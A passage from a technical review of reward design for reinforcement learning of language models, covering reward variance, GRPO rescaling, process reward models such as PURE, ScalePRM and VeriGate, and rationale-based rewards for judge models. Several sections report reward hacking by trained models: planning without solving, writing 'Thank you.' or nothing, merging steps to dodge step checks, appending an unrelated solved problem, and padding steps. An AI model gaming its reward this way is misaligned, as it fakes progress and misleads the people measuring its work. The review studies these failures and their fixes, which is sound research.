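Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three traces, and two reward models score them.

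| | Worst trace | Middle trace | Best trace | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reward model | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Less accurate reward model | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.20 |

The accurate reward model is better for selection because it picks the best trace, while the other picks the middle one. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection.

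In training, a simple algorithm changes each trace's probability in proportion to how far its reward is from the mean. The best trace's reward is 0.01 above the mean with the accurate reward model and about 0.27 above it with the less accurate one, so the less accurate model raises that trace's probability about 27 times as strongly. It raises the middle trace's probability even more, so the policy would eventually produce the middle trace more often than the best one. But at first both traces gain probability at the expense of the worst, and for a while the policy improves much faster than it would with the accurate model.

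Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance. If r is the reward for an output and r̄ is the average reward over the outputs the policy would write for that prompt, then

reward variance = average of (r − r̄)²

When the variance is low, the gradient (the direction and size of the training update) is close to zero. They prove that it can't grow quickly from there, because its own rate of change is also small. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is therefore at least proportional to

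(reward variance)^(−1/3)

In the example, the variances differ by a factor of about 3,000, so, all else equal, this minimum is about 14 times as long for the accurate reward model. The formula gives only a lower bound, so the ratio of the actual times could be larger or smaller.

Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model. It can also be fast with one that ranks nearly every pair of outputs wrongly, as long as that model gives a single excellent output a much higher reward than everything else. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output.

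To test the idea on real language models, they trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models. Another reward model stood in for people and provided the "true" rewards. They also made a reward model with perfect accuracy but low variance by dividing the true rewards by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This kept every ranking the same but gave the outputs for each of those prompts nearly equal rewards.

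The policy improved more slowly with this version than with reward models that correctly ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's outputs. For roughly the first pass through the training prompts, one of these less accurate reward models worked better than the true reward. But with longer training, policies trained on the less accurate models stopped improving sooner and could get worse.

After half a pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with a measure that combined variance and accuracy. These figures come from about half a dozen reward models. In two similar experiments with a smaller policy, the correlation with variance was only 0.41 and 0.26. The experiments support the claim that accuracy alone isn't enough, but they don't show that variance reliably predicts how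 much a policy will improve.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four publicly available reward models and found that the best reward model for training varied by policy. This suggests that no benchmark can rank diagnostics as rewards without specifying the policy, even though a diagnostic can have a fixed accuracy on the benchmark.

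### What GRPO's rescaling changes

GRPO seems to avoid the problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If the three traces in the example form a group, their advantages are as follows.

| | Worst trace | Middle trace | Best trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reward model | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| Less accurate reward model | −1.41 | +0.82 | +0.59 |

After rescaling, the accurate reward model gives the best trace about twice the advantage that the other model does, so its low variance is no longer a drawback. In a group of only two outputs, GRPO assigns advantages of +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, regardless of the size of the difference.

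GRPO should also undo the change that Razin and colleagues made to create their low-variance reward model. Dividing all the rewards for a prompt by 1,000 divides their standard deviation by 1,000 too, so the advantages stay the same. Ignoring the penalty for drifting from the reference model, that reward model should then work as well for training as the true reward.

But rescaling enlarges small differences whether they are real or noise. A random error of about 0.02 in each score could easily reverse the accurate reward model's ranking, and GRPO would turn the reversed ranking into advantages of the usual size. The same error would rarely change the other reward model's ranking of the two better traces above the worst. With rescaling, a low-variance reward therefore has to be precise as well as accurate on average.

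Razin and colleagues similarly note that multiplying all rewards by a constant also amplifies noise. In preliminary experiments, doing this didn't change their results. But those experiments don't establish what GRPO would do, because GRPO rescales each group separately rather than applying the same constant to every prompt.

Their tests of accuracy against variance used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide the difference by the rewards' standard deviation. They used GRPO only to repeat the experiment with different policies and public reward models. The slow learning they found with an accurate reward model may therefore not carry over to GRPO.

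### Writing new problems from a model's mistakes

A diagnosis can also guide a correction without serving as a score. *DIAG* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's mistakes to decide what it should practise next. A larger teacher model reads the student's faulty trace and writes a new problem that tests the same misconception. In the paper's example, the student compares how well two hypotheses explain the evidence but ignores how likely each was to begin with. The teacher then writes a problem where the initial probabilities are extreme, so that ignoring them leads to an obviously wrong answer.

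The student tries each problem several times, and a program checks its final answers against the teacher's. If some attempts are right and others wrong, one of each forms a training pair. The student then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the right attempt more probable relative to the wrong one.

Problems that are too easy or too hard produce no pairs. If the student has a probability p of solving a problem and makes K independent attempts, the probability of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is

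1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

With four attempts, this is 88% when p is 0.5 but only 19% when p is 0.95, so a fixed set of problems tends to become less useful as the student improves.

DIAG adjusts the problems after each round. It favours topics that have produced many pairs, but pulls estimates based on few problems towards the overall average, so that two lucky results don't make a topic look perfect. It also chooses a share of the topics and difficulties at random, and raises that share when fewer problems produce pairs. In a run of ten rounds, the share of problems that produced a pair rose from about 59% to 83%. With fixed problem sets, it fell to around 55%.

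Chen and colleagues tested three student models on eight mathematics benchmarks and gave every method the same number of student attempts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they also removed parts of the information given to the teacher.

| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.4% |
| Fixed public dataset | 49.7% |
| Fixed set written by the teacher | 50.9% |
| DIAG, teacher sees only the topic and difficulty | 51.3% |
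| DIAG, teacher also sees the failed problem | 52.1% |
| DIAG, teacher also sees the student's wrong trace | 52.8% |

Full DIAG improved accuracy by 4.4 points, but a fixed set of problems written by the teacher was enough for more than half of that gain. Giving the teacher the student's wrong trace added 0.7 points. This is the best estimate of what the diagnosis contributed, because without the trace the teacher's input shows that the student failed but not how.

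The results for the other two students were similar. DIAG beat the fixed teacher-written problems by 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The consistency is encouraging, but the comparisons have no error bars, and two of the eight benchmarks are small enough for a few questions to affect the average.

DIAG could be better just because it produces more pairs, so Chen and colleagues also compared methods using about 8,000 pairs each. DIAG reached 50.7%, compared with 50.1% for a method whose teacher saw failed problems but not wrong traces, and 49.7% for training on fixed problems. DIAG's pairs therefore seem slightly more useful, although DIAG also chose its topics differently.

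The method needs a capable teacher, which was Qwen3-235B in these experiments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a teacher may be unavailable or too expensive. They also acknowledge that they tested DIAG only on mathematics, where a program can check answers. They didn't measure how often the teacher identified the student's actual misconception. A new problem on the same topic might help the student even if the teacher had misunderstood the mistake.

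DIAG also relies on DPO to assign credit, and DPO compares whole traces. The teacher may identify exactly which step was wrong, but the training update doesn't use that information, so it raises or lowers the probability of sound and unsound steps together.

Which trace is preferred depends only on the final answer. DIAG collects mistakes from problems that the student solves only some of the time, and it counts only attempts with wrong answers as mistakes. If a student misapplied the digit-sum rule to conclude that 91 is not prime, its answer would be right, so the error would never reach the teacher, and DPO could use that trace as the preferred one.

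## Rewarding individual reasoning steps

An outcome reward reinforces the digit-sum rule as strongly as the factorization of 91. Step rewards from a process reward model (PRM) could make sound steps more likely and faulty ones less likely. But each step also affects the steps that follow it, so the training algorithm needs a rule for combining these rewards, and with the wrong rule a model can learn to stop solving problems.

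### From step scores to a policy update

The usual procedure has four stages:

1. A program splits the trace into steps, for example at every blank line.
2. The PRM scores each step.
3. The algorithm combines the scores into a return for each token, which measures how well the trace goes from that token's step onwards.
4. It subtracts a baseline, such as the average return of other traces for the same question, to get the token's advantage for the update.

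Reinforcement learning normally combines scores by adding them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward of a whole trace as the sum of its step scores. The return for step t is then the sum of the scores from step t to the end. (Many algorithms also give later scores less weight, which the examples here ignore.)

Adding up step scores lets good steps make up for a bad one. Suppose a PRM scores the steps of one trace 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.9, and the steps of a sound but less polished trace 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The totals are 1.9 and 1.8, so the trace with the mistake ranks higher. Using each trace's lowest step score instead gives −0.8 and 0.6, so the sound trace ranks higher.

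The choice also changes which steps get the credit. These are the returns for the trace with the mistake:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Return with the sum | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Return with the minimum | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

With the sum, even the wrong step has a positive return because the good step after it outweighs it. The minimum is closer to how people judge a proof, where one false step invalidates the argument. But the minimum gives the same score to a trace with one bad step and a trace with five equally bad ones.

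### PURE and the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, introduced a training method called PURE that uses the minimum. They note that researchers often use the lowest step score to choose among finished solutions, so training on the sum pursues a different goal from selection. If r_t is the score of step t, n is the number of steps and w is the worst step, the return is

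G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps before the worst one share its low return because they led to it. Steps after it get nothing.

PURE doesn't need new code for these returns. It rescales the scores and then adds them up as usual:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

Lower scores get more weight, and a smaller T makes the weighting more extreme. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the −0.8 in the example keeps practically all of its value and the three 0.9s shrink to nearly zero, so the sum of the rescaled scores is almost exactly the minimum.

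In one of their training examples, a model wrote nine steps about rotating a complex number. The first three set up the problem, and the other six tried to solve it and made several mistakes. With summation, the first three steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the other six had negative returns, including the fourth, which was correct. Training on these returns teaches the model to set up problems and not to solve them. With PURE, all nine returns were negative, and the lowest was at the first mistake.

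To compare the two rules in training, Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. With summation, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

They also compared PURE's step rewards with an outcome reward from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. In a third set of runs, they combined both rewards but gave the verifier answers to only a tenth of the problems.

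| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Step rewards | Step rewards and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Step rewards alone worked roughly as well as the outcome reward and took about 30% as many training steps. Combining the two worked best on all three models.

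The combination's largest lead over the outcome reward, 5 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is less reliable than it looks because 4.5 of those points come from a single benchmark, AMC23, where the difference was nine questions out of 40. The combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points on the other two models, and AMC23 contributed at most one point to each lead.

Cheng and colleagues also report scores from the best checkpoint saved during each run. This favors the runs that used only step rewards, because those runs later went wrong. Someone without correct answers to check against would have had trouble telling when to stop training.

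### How models exploited the step rewards

Cheng and colleagues recorded three kinds of reward hacking.

Summing step rewards encourages models to plan without solving the problem. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven tidy steps about which identities it might apply but never put in a number.

In one version of the algorithm, the baseline taught the model to write its whole solution as one step. The algorithm subtracted the average step reward of the other traces from every step, so traces with more steps lost more reward. If two traces both have a total of 0.6 and the average is 0.1, a trace with two steps keeps 0.4 and a trace with six steps keeps nothing. The model learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps, so the PRM could no longer check its work step by step. In the published example, the solution is a single block and gives the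 median of an isosceles triangle as √545, when the correct length is 30. PURE avoids this bias by calculating the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum output length rather than the actual length.

**Writing nothing relevant.** Some models replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty. The PRM judged each step from only the question and the earlier text, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. Using the minimum step score as the reward doesn't prevent this and may even encourage it, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, making it safest to attempt nothing.

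Every run that relied on step rewards alone ended in reward hacking. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the hacking began at step 270, when the process reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. Using the minimum had delayed this by a couple of hundred steps.

Adding verified answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to keep training about as stable as it was with the outcome reward alone. This probably works because a policy that replies "Thank you." to everything loses reward whenever a problem has a known answer.

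But verifying answers doesn't always prevent training from collapsing. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. By step 361, some of the long, highly repetitive responses had begun to end in correct answers, so the verifier rewarded them. Accuracy crashed within five updates.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that these responses caused the collapse. They tried giving the repetitive responses no reward, but this didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition check missed. This result fits their explanation, but it would also fit if the repetition was an early symptom of a policy that was already breaking down.

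The same divergence appears outside mathematics. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a PRM on 10,000 attempts at a task and then used it to train a policy. The process reward kept rising, while the success rate peaked and then fell. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on PRM scores alone and obtained rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. They conclude that current PRMs are better at detecting fluent reasoning than at checking whether it is correct. Their policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model working on olympiad-qualifying problems, so its accuracy might have stayed low with any reward, but that doesn't explain why the PRM scored its failed attempts so highly.

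### Other reward designs and their loopholes

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of PRM, which writes out its judgment of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tried several ways of turning these judgments into rewards, each of which had a different loophole.

| Reward design | What the model learned to do |
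|---|---|
| The final verdict, with no check on format | Append a different problem that it could solve |
| 60% the verdict, 40% the share of steps marked correct | Split simple operations into many steps |
| The verdict, applied only to steps whose labels agree with it | Write more and more steps |
| 80% the verdict, 20% step rewards divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step |

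In the appending case, the model attempted the real problem, failed, and then added an unrelated problem with a correct solution. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave full marks. Rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. A reward model that gave only a verdict failed in the same way after about 400 steps, so step scores weren't the cause. Rahman and colleagues fixed the failure by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

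Step inflation, by contrast, comes directly from averaging. If k of n steps are correct and y is 1 for a positive verdict and 0 for a negative one, the reward is

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

If one step is wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.75 in a four-step solution and 0.95 in a 20-step solution, so padding a solution makes a mistake lower the share less. One problem took the model 19 steps early in training and 39 steps later, with simple additions spread over several lines.

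In that case, going from 19 steps to 39 with one wrong step raises the reward by only about 0.01. But when all the traces in a group have the same verdict, GRPO's rescaling can turn even a difference that small into advantages of the usual size.

The third design, which Rahman and colleagues call selective advantage, sensibly avoids penalizing correct steps in a failed solution or rewarding wrong steps in a successful one. But the PRM was poor at judging long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. The formula removes nearly all of the penalty from a failed solution when nearly all of its steps pass, so it penalizes a long failure less than a short one.

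The last design led to the opposite behavior. Rahman and colleagues explain that one correct step earns a reward of 1, while each of ten correct steps earns 1/10. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the ten rewards also add up to 1. The difference comes from subtracting the average step reward from every step. If the average is 0.1, the ten-step solution totals 0 and the one-step solution totals 0.9. The same bias led PURE's models to avoid blank lines.

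In the paper's main result, its best PRM beat an outcome reward based on known answers, averaging 47.4% against 43.9% on six benchmarks. But the reward was only the PRM's final verdict, and every token in a trace received the same advantage. The result is therefore good evidence that a model which checks the reasoning can be a better judge of whole solutions than an answer key, but not evidence for giving steps separate credit.

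A smaller comparison on three benchmarks gives evidence on whether crediting steps separately helps. Selective advantage averaged 44.0%, the verdict alone about 41%, and the outcome reward 38%. Step-level credit therefore added about three points over the verdict alone in its best form, selective advantage. It did harm when the step labels were averaged, which was the worst of the four PRM designs.

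The PRM that was better at finding errors was again the worse reward. A version that gave only labels had an F1 score of 67.5 on ProcessBench, against 65.7 for a version that also explained its labels. When the two were used as rewards, the version with explanations scored 47.4%, against 44.1% for the version without them.

### Letting step scores count only when the verifier can't help

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) keeps the outcome reward and examines where it falls short. When every trace in a group fails, the outcome reward gives GRPO no training signal. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all eight traces in a group will fail about 66% of the time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 45.6% of the problems in the MATH training set produced only failures, and an epoch of GRPO lowered this to just 39.9%.

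VeriGate treats each group of traces according to the verifier's results:

- If some traces are right and others wrong, it uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM.
- If all are wrong, it uses the PRM's step scores.
- If all are right, it doesn't use the PRM, because the model can already solve the problem.

When VeriGate uses the PRM, it gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores in the trace. It then subtracts the average of these sums across all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Summing scores ruined training in PURE's experiments, but VeriGate does it only for groups where every trace has failed.

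Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several rewards and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. These are the averages of their results:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Outcome reward (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of the step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, only when all traces fail | 26.7% |
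| VeriGate's step rewards on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the gate. Adding it raised the score from 10.0% to 26.7% for the crude product of step scores, and from 21.7% to 27.8% for VeriGate's own step rewards. With the gate in place, VeriGate's more careful way of assigning credit scored only about one point higher than the product. VeriGate also beat the better of the two outcome-reward methods by about one point.

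Agrawal and colleagues report improvements in average accuracy of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These figures are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, average accuracy rose by about 3.0 and 1.6. Most of the larger model's 12% comes from the AIME benchmark, where one more correct answer out of 30 raised accuracy from 6.67% to 10%, a relative gain of 50%.

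They also prove that VeriGate resists one kind of reward hacking. If a change in style adds the same amount to every step's return for a problem, or multiplies every return by the same positive number, the advantages don't change. The proof is correct, but it applies to the returns, not the PRM's scores. If a style adds 0.1 to every score in a ten-step trace, the first step's return rises by 1.0 and the last step's by 0.1. Longer traces and earlier steps would therefore still benefit from a PRM that is too generous.

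In another test, they trained only on 2,969 problems where every trace had failed after an epoch of GRPO. The model averaged 14.9% with the outcome reward, 23.4% with the product of the step scores, and 24.7% with VeriGate. They give no score for the model before this training, so some of the gap may exist because the outcome reward made the model worse. Still, one would expect step rewards to help most on these problems, where the outcome reward was nearly always zero, and even the crude product of step scores did much better.

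The evidence for better reasoning is weaker than the evidence for better accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues scored the trained models' traces with Math-Shepherd's PRM, which was not used in training. VeriGate's traces averaged 0.14, and those of the model trained on the product averaged 0.03. But the two models answered correctly about equally often, 1.6% and 1.7% of the time, and Math-Shepherd's PRM is poor at finding errors.

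### Step rewards in large models

The best-known decision against step rewards came before all three of these methods. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), its report on training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, summarizes its reasons:

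- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining.

DeepSeek used simple rules for accuracy and format in the early stage of the project that produced R1-Zero.

Later work supports much of this. In both PURE and ScalePRM, models exploited the definition of a step, and every PURE run trained on step rewards alone ended in reward hacking. "Inevitably" is too strong for rewards that also depend on verified answers, although one of PURE's runs with such rewards also collapsed.

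There is little public evidence that leading models have since moved to step rewards. In 2026, Agrawal and colleagues still described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a core driver of progress in large reasoning models. Companies don't publish every detail of how they train their best models, so some may use step rewards without reporting it. But the published successes come from much smaller models, and the gains may not carry over to larger ones.

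### When step rewards have beaten outcome rewards

Most of the successful comparisons keep the final answer in the reward. PURE did best with a tenth of the answers, and VeriGate uses the PRM only where the verifier has no preference. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly corrects for the PRM's bias on traces with wrong answers. It reports consistent gains and attributes them to this correction and to giving unstable scores less weight, not simply to adding process rewards. Mixing the two kinds of reward isn't enough by itself. When Agrawal and colleagues added the outcome reward to every step score on every problem, accuracy didn't consistently improve and sometimes fell.

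A simpler option is to reward a correct answer only if the reasoning is also sound. *PRIME* (2026) tested this with a large judge model as the verifier. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, it raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 43.2% to 47.1% for Qwen3-14B-Base. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that adding process verification to the reward improved performance by 4–5% on problems harder than those in training. A reward weighted 20% on outcome and 80% on process worked well, and rewarding the answer only when the process was valid also helped substantially.

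These conditional rewards give the digit-sum trace nothing and make the hacks above less effective. A blank response or an endless plan has no correct answer to reward, and extra steps earn nothing. However, individual steps no longer receive credit, so a trace with nine sound steps and one bad one fails entirely.

That loss matters most when a model rarely succeeds. On problems where every trace is wrong, neither a conditional reward nor an outcome reward provides any signal, so separate step scores are the only source of guidance. The case for step rewards is therefore strongest on hard problems, with a verifier replacing them once some traces succeed.

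*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step rewards without a constraint on the whole trace can produce overly long reasoning, as they did in ScalePRM. An answer key can limit the damage from bad step scores, but some tasks, such as comparing two advertisements or resolving a moral dilemma, may have no correct answer.

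## Rewarding the considerations that human preferences imply

When a task has no correct answer, a process reward can't simply check each step for correctness. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) argues that the value of a trace may then depend on whether, as a whole, it addresses the user's intent, the constraints and the trade-offs. A process reward for such tasks therefore needs some account of what people care about and a way to judge whether the trace addresses it.

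Researchers have drawn the considerations behind human preferences from reasons that experts wrote down, comparisons of preferred and rejected answers, and a model's guesses about what a user left unsaid.

### Matching the experts' reasons

Wang and colleagues at Qwen turned Rationale Consistency, their measure of how many of the experts' reasons a model gives, into a reward for training generative reward models. The listing and matching work much as in the evaluation, but the reward is the average precision of the ordered list, a measure borrowed from information retrieval:

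rationale reward = (1/n) Σ P@k, summing over the ranks k that hold a matching reason

where n is the number of human reasons and P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match.

Suppose the experts gave four reasons. If the model's first and third reasons match, P@1 is 1 and P@3 is 2/3, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the reward is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16. Both lists match half of the experts' reasons, but the first list's reward is more than twice as large because its matches come earlier.

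The final reward equals the rationale reward if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. In the comparison of ads for Tips, o3-mini would get 0 despite its correct verdict because none of its reasons matched. o3 would get 0.75 if its three matching reasons came first.

The product also gives GRPO a training signal when every verdict in a group is right. Suppose four judgments reach the right verdict with rationale rewards of 0.42, 0.16, 0 and 0. An outcome reward would give all four an advantage of 0, while the product gives them advantages of about +1.6, +0.1, −0.85 and −0.85.

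Average precision can penalize the model for listing something the experts missed. In the Valencia Inferno example, the experts gave three reasons. The model listed one of them, along with a misspelled name that the experts hadn't mentioned. The matching reason would earn 1/3 if it came first, but only 1/6 if it came second, after the misspelling. Training would therefore push such observations towards the end of the model's list.

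Wang and colleagues want the model to put the core reasons first, but the formula gives every human reason the same weight. A complaint about the hashtags in the Tips ads gets as much reward as a complaint that the ads never name the product. Reasons listed after the last match don't lower the reward, and the five-reason limit used for evaluation doesn't apply in training, so a model has a weak incentive to keep listing reasons. With four human reasons, a third match at rank 20 adds only about 0.04.

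### Benchmark results for the rationale reward

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with this reward and compared them with versions trained the same way on the verdict alone. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences between responses regardless of style, and JudgeBench tests it on hard knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Verdict alone | Verdict and reasons | Gain in points |
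|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% | 6.3 |

(The paper's text gives the larger model's gains as 3% and 7%, slightly more than its table supports.)

JudgeBench has 350 comparisons, so the 6.3-point gain is 22 more correct verdicts. Twelve of these were on knowledge questions and eight on code. On RM-Bench, the larger model improved on chat (from 68.7% to 74.9%) and code, but not on mathematics or safety.

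This is one of the cleaner comparisons in the literature because only the reward differs. But only one of the two rewards uses the experts' written reasons, so the gain may come from more detailed human feedback as much as from supervising reasoning.

Wang and colleagues next tested whether a better judge also trains a better policy. They used each version of the larger reward model to train the same policy for 90 steps, then tested it on Arena Hard v2, where a judge model compares responses with a baseline's. On creative writing, the policy scored 62.0% with the verdict-only reward model and 69.1% with the one trained on reasons, with clearly separate confidence intervals. On hard prompts, it scored 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping intervals. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a careless judge fails to check, as happened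 with o3-mini.

This experiment scored only the reward model's reasons. The reward model judged the policy's responses better as a result, but the policy received no reward for its own reasoning.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that a judge's reasons matter when it is used to train a policy. The study trained the same policy with each of two existing reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but its test scores collapsed with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. The two models also differ in size and training, so their reasons may not explain the different results.

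Their own training method uses an all-or-nothing version of the same idea. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and a judge model accepts the reasons as matching the reference, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, merging the human comments where there were any and otherwise explaining the known verdict. Compared with verdict-only training, this changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +3.9 points across two model sizes and three benchmarks, averaging about +0.9. These gains are much smaller than those Wang and colleagues found, although Lai and colleagues also report that policies trained with their reward models improved consistently.

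### Keeping the verdict tied to the reasons

Wang and colleagues also tried the rationale reward alone, and the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. They mention this only in a short note without figures, but the result makes sense. If only the list of faults is rewarded, a judgment that lists the right faults gets the same reward whichever response it picks, so GRPO strengthens right and wrong verdicts equally. They call this reward hacking, although the contradictory verdicts earned the model no extra reward.

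Multiplying by the verdict restores that incentive, but it still doesn't check whether the verdict follows from the reasons. Because the experts' lists can include criticisms of both responses, a model could name the right faults, weigh them badly or not at all, and still pick the winner.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, press this objection. A list of reasons can resemble a reference and still rely on unsupported claims, or differ from it and be perfectly valid. Their method, DeCert, uses no reference explanations. It scores each judgment on three things:

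- soundness, meaning that its claims have support in the responses and its inferences follow;
- coverage of the important differences between the responses;
- decision support, meaning that the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The third score is based on the worst case. Suppose accuracy counts for 60% of the decision and tone for 40%, and each is scored from −1 (B is much better) to +1 (A is much better). The judge establishes that A leads by at least 0.5 on accuracy and picks A without mentioning tone. If B were much better on tone, the total would be 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, so the judge's reasons don't yet justify the verdict. If the judge also establishes that A and B are equal on tone, the worst case rises to +0.3 and the reasons justify the verdict.

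DeCert takes the geometric mean of the three scores, so a high score on one can't make up for a score near zero on another. It then builds training pairs for DPO, always ranking a correct verdict above an incorrect one. When all the sampled verdicts are correct, it ranks the best-justified judgment above the worst-justified one.

| Model | Benchmark | Verdict alone | DeCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
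| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | 39.1% | 42.6% |

The gains of 2.7 to 3.7 points suggest that supervising reasons can help even without human explanations. But about 3,000 of DeCert's 8,000 pairs come from questions where every verdict was correct, and verdict-only training can't form pairs from those, so it may have had less data. (The absolute scores are not comparable with the Qwen team's. Sun and colleagues count a JudgeBench answer only if it is right in both orders of presentation, and one model that appears in both papers, GRAM-R², scores 81.0% in one and 43.7% in the other.)

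DeCert also relies on a language model to list the important differences between the responses, and nobody has checked that list against the reasons people would give.

### Inferring a checklist from the preferred answer

Many preference datasets record which answer people preferred but not why. Liu and colleagues' Thinking Checklist Reward (TCR) uses GPT-4o to infer the reasons. For each training question, GPT-4o reads the preferred and rejected answers and lists what the preferred one seems to take into account and the rejected one overlooks.

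The 13,827 checklists have three to seven items each. Some items are specific to the question, such as one for a word puzzle about keeping to five-letter words that begin with "al" and end with "e". Others, such as one about considering exceptions and edge cases, could apply to almost any question.

TCR scores the policy's own reasoning trace. A judge model rates the trace on each item as very poor (2), poor (4), adequate (6), good (8) or excellent (10). If s is the average rating,

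checklist reward = max((s − 6)/4, 0)

A trace that averages 8 gets 0.5, and a trace that is merely adequate gets nothing.

Better traces tend to come with better answers. In tests on Qwen3 models, checklist scores had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.50 with scores for the final answer. To avoid rewarding the same quality twice, TCR subtracts the part of the checklist reward that the outcome reward predicts. It keeps a running average, α, of the ratio between the two rewards, and calculates

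surplus = max(checklist reward − α × outcome reward, 0)

With a checklist reward of 0.5, an outcome reward of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.6, the surplus is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The total is then

reward = 0.9 × outcome reward + 0.1 × format reward + 0.05 × surplus

where the format reward is 1 if the response separates its trace from its answer correctly. The example comes to 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.56.

The surplus adds only 0.01, about as much as one extra point on the outcome reward model's raw scale, which spans 95 points, so it will rarely outweigh a clear difference in answer quality. But training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, like GRPO, rescales rewards within each group, so the surplus can matter a lot when a group's answers score almost the same.

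When two traces have the same checklist reward, the subtraction gives the larger surplus to the one with the worse answer. If the outcome reward in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the surplus would rise from 0.2 to 0.32. This is harmless at the weights used here, because the larger surplus adds only 0.006 to the total reward, while the worse answer lowers it by 0.18.

### How much the checklists helped

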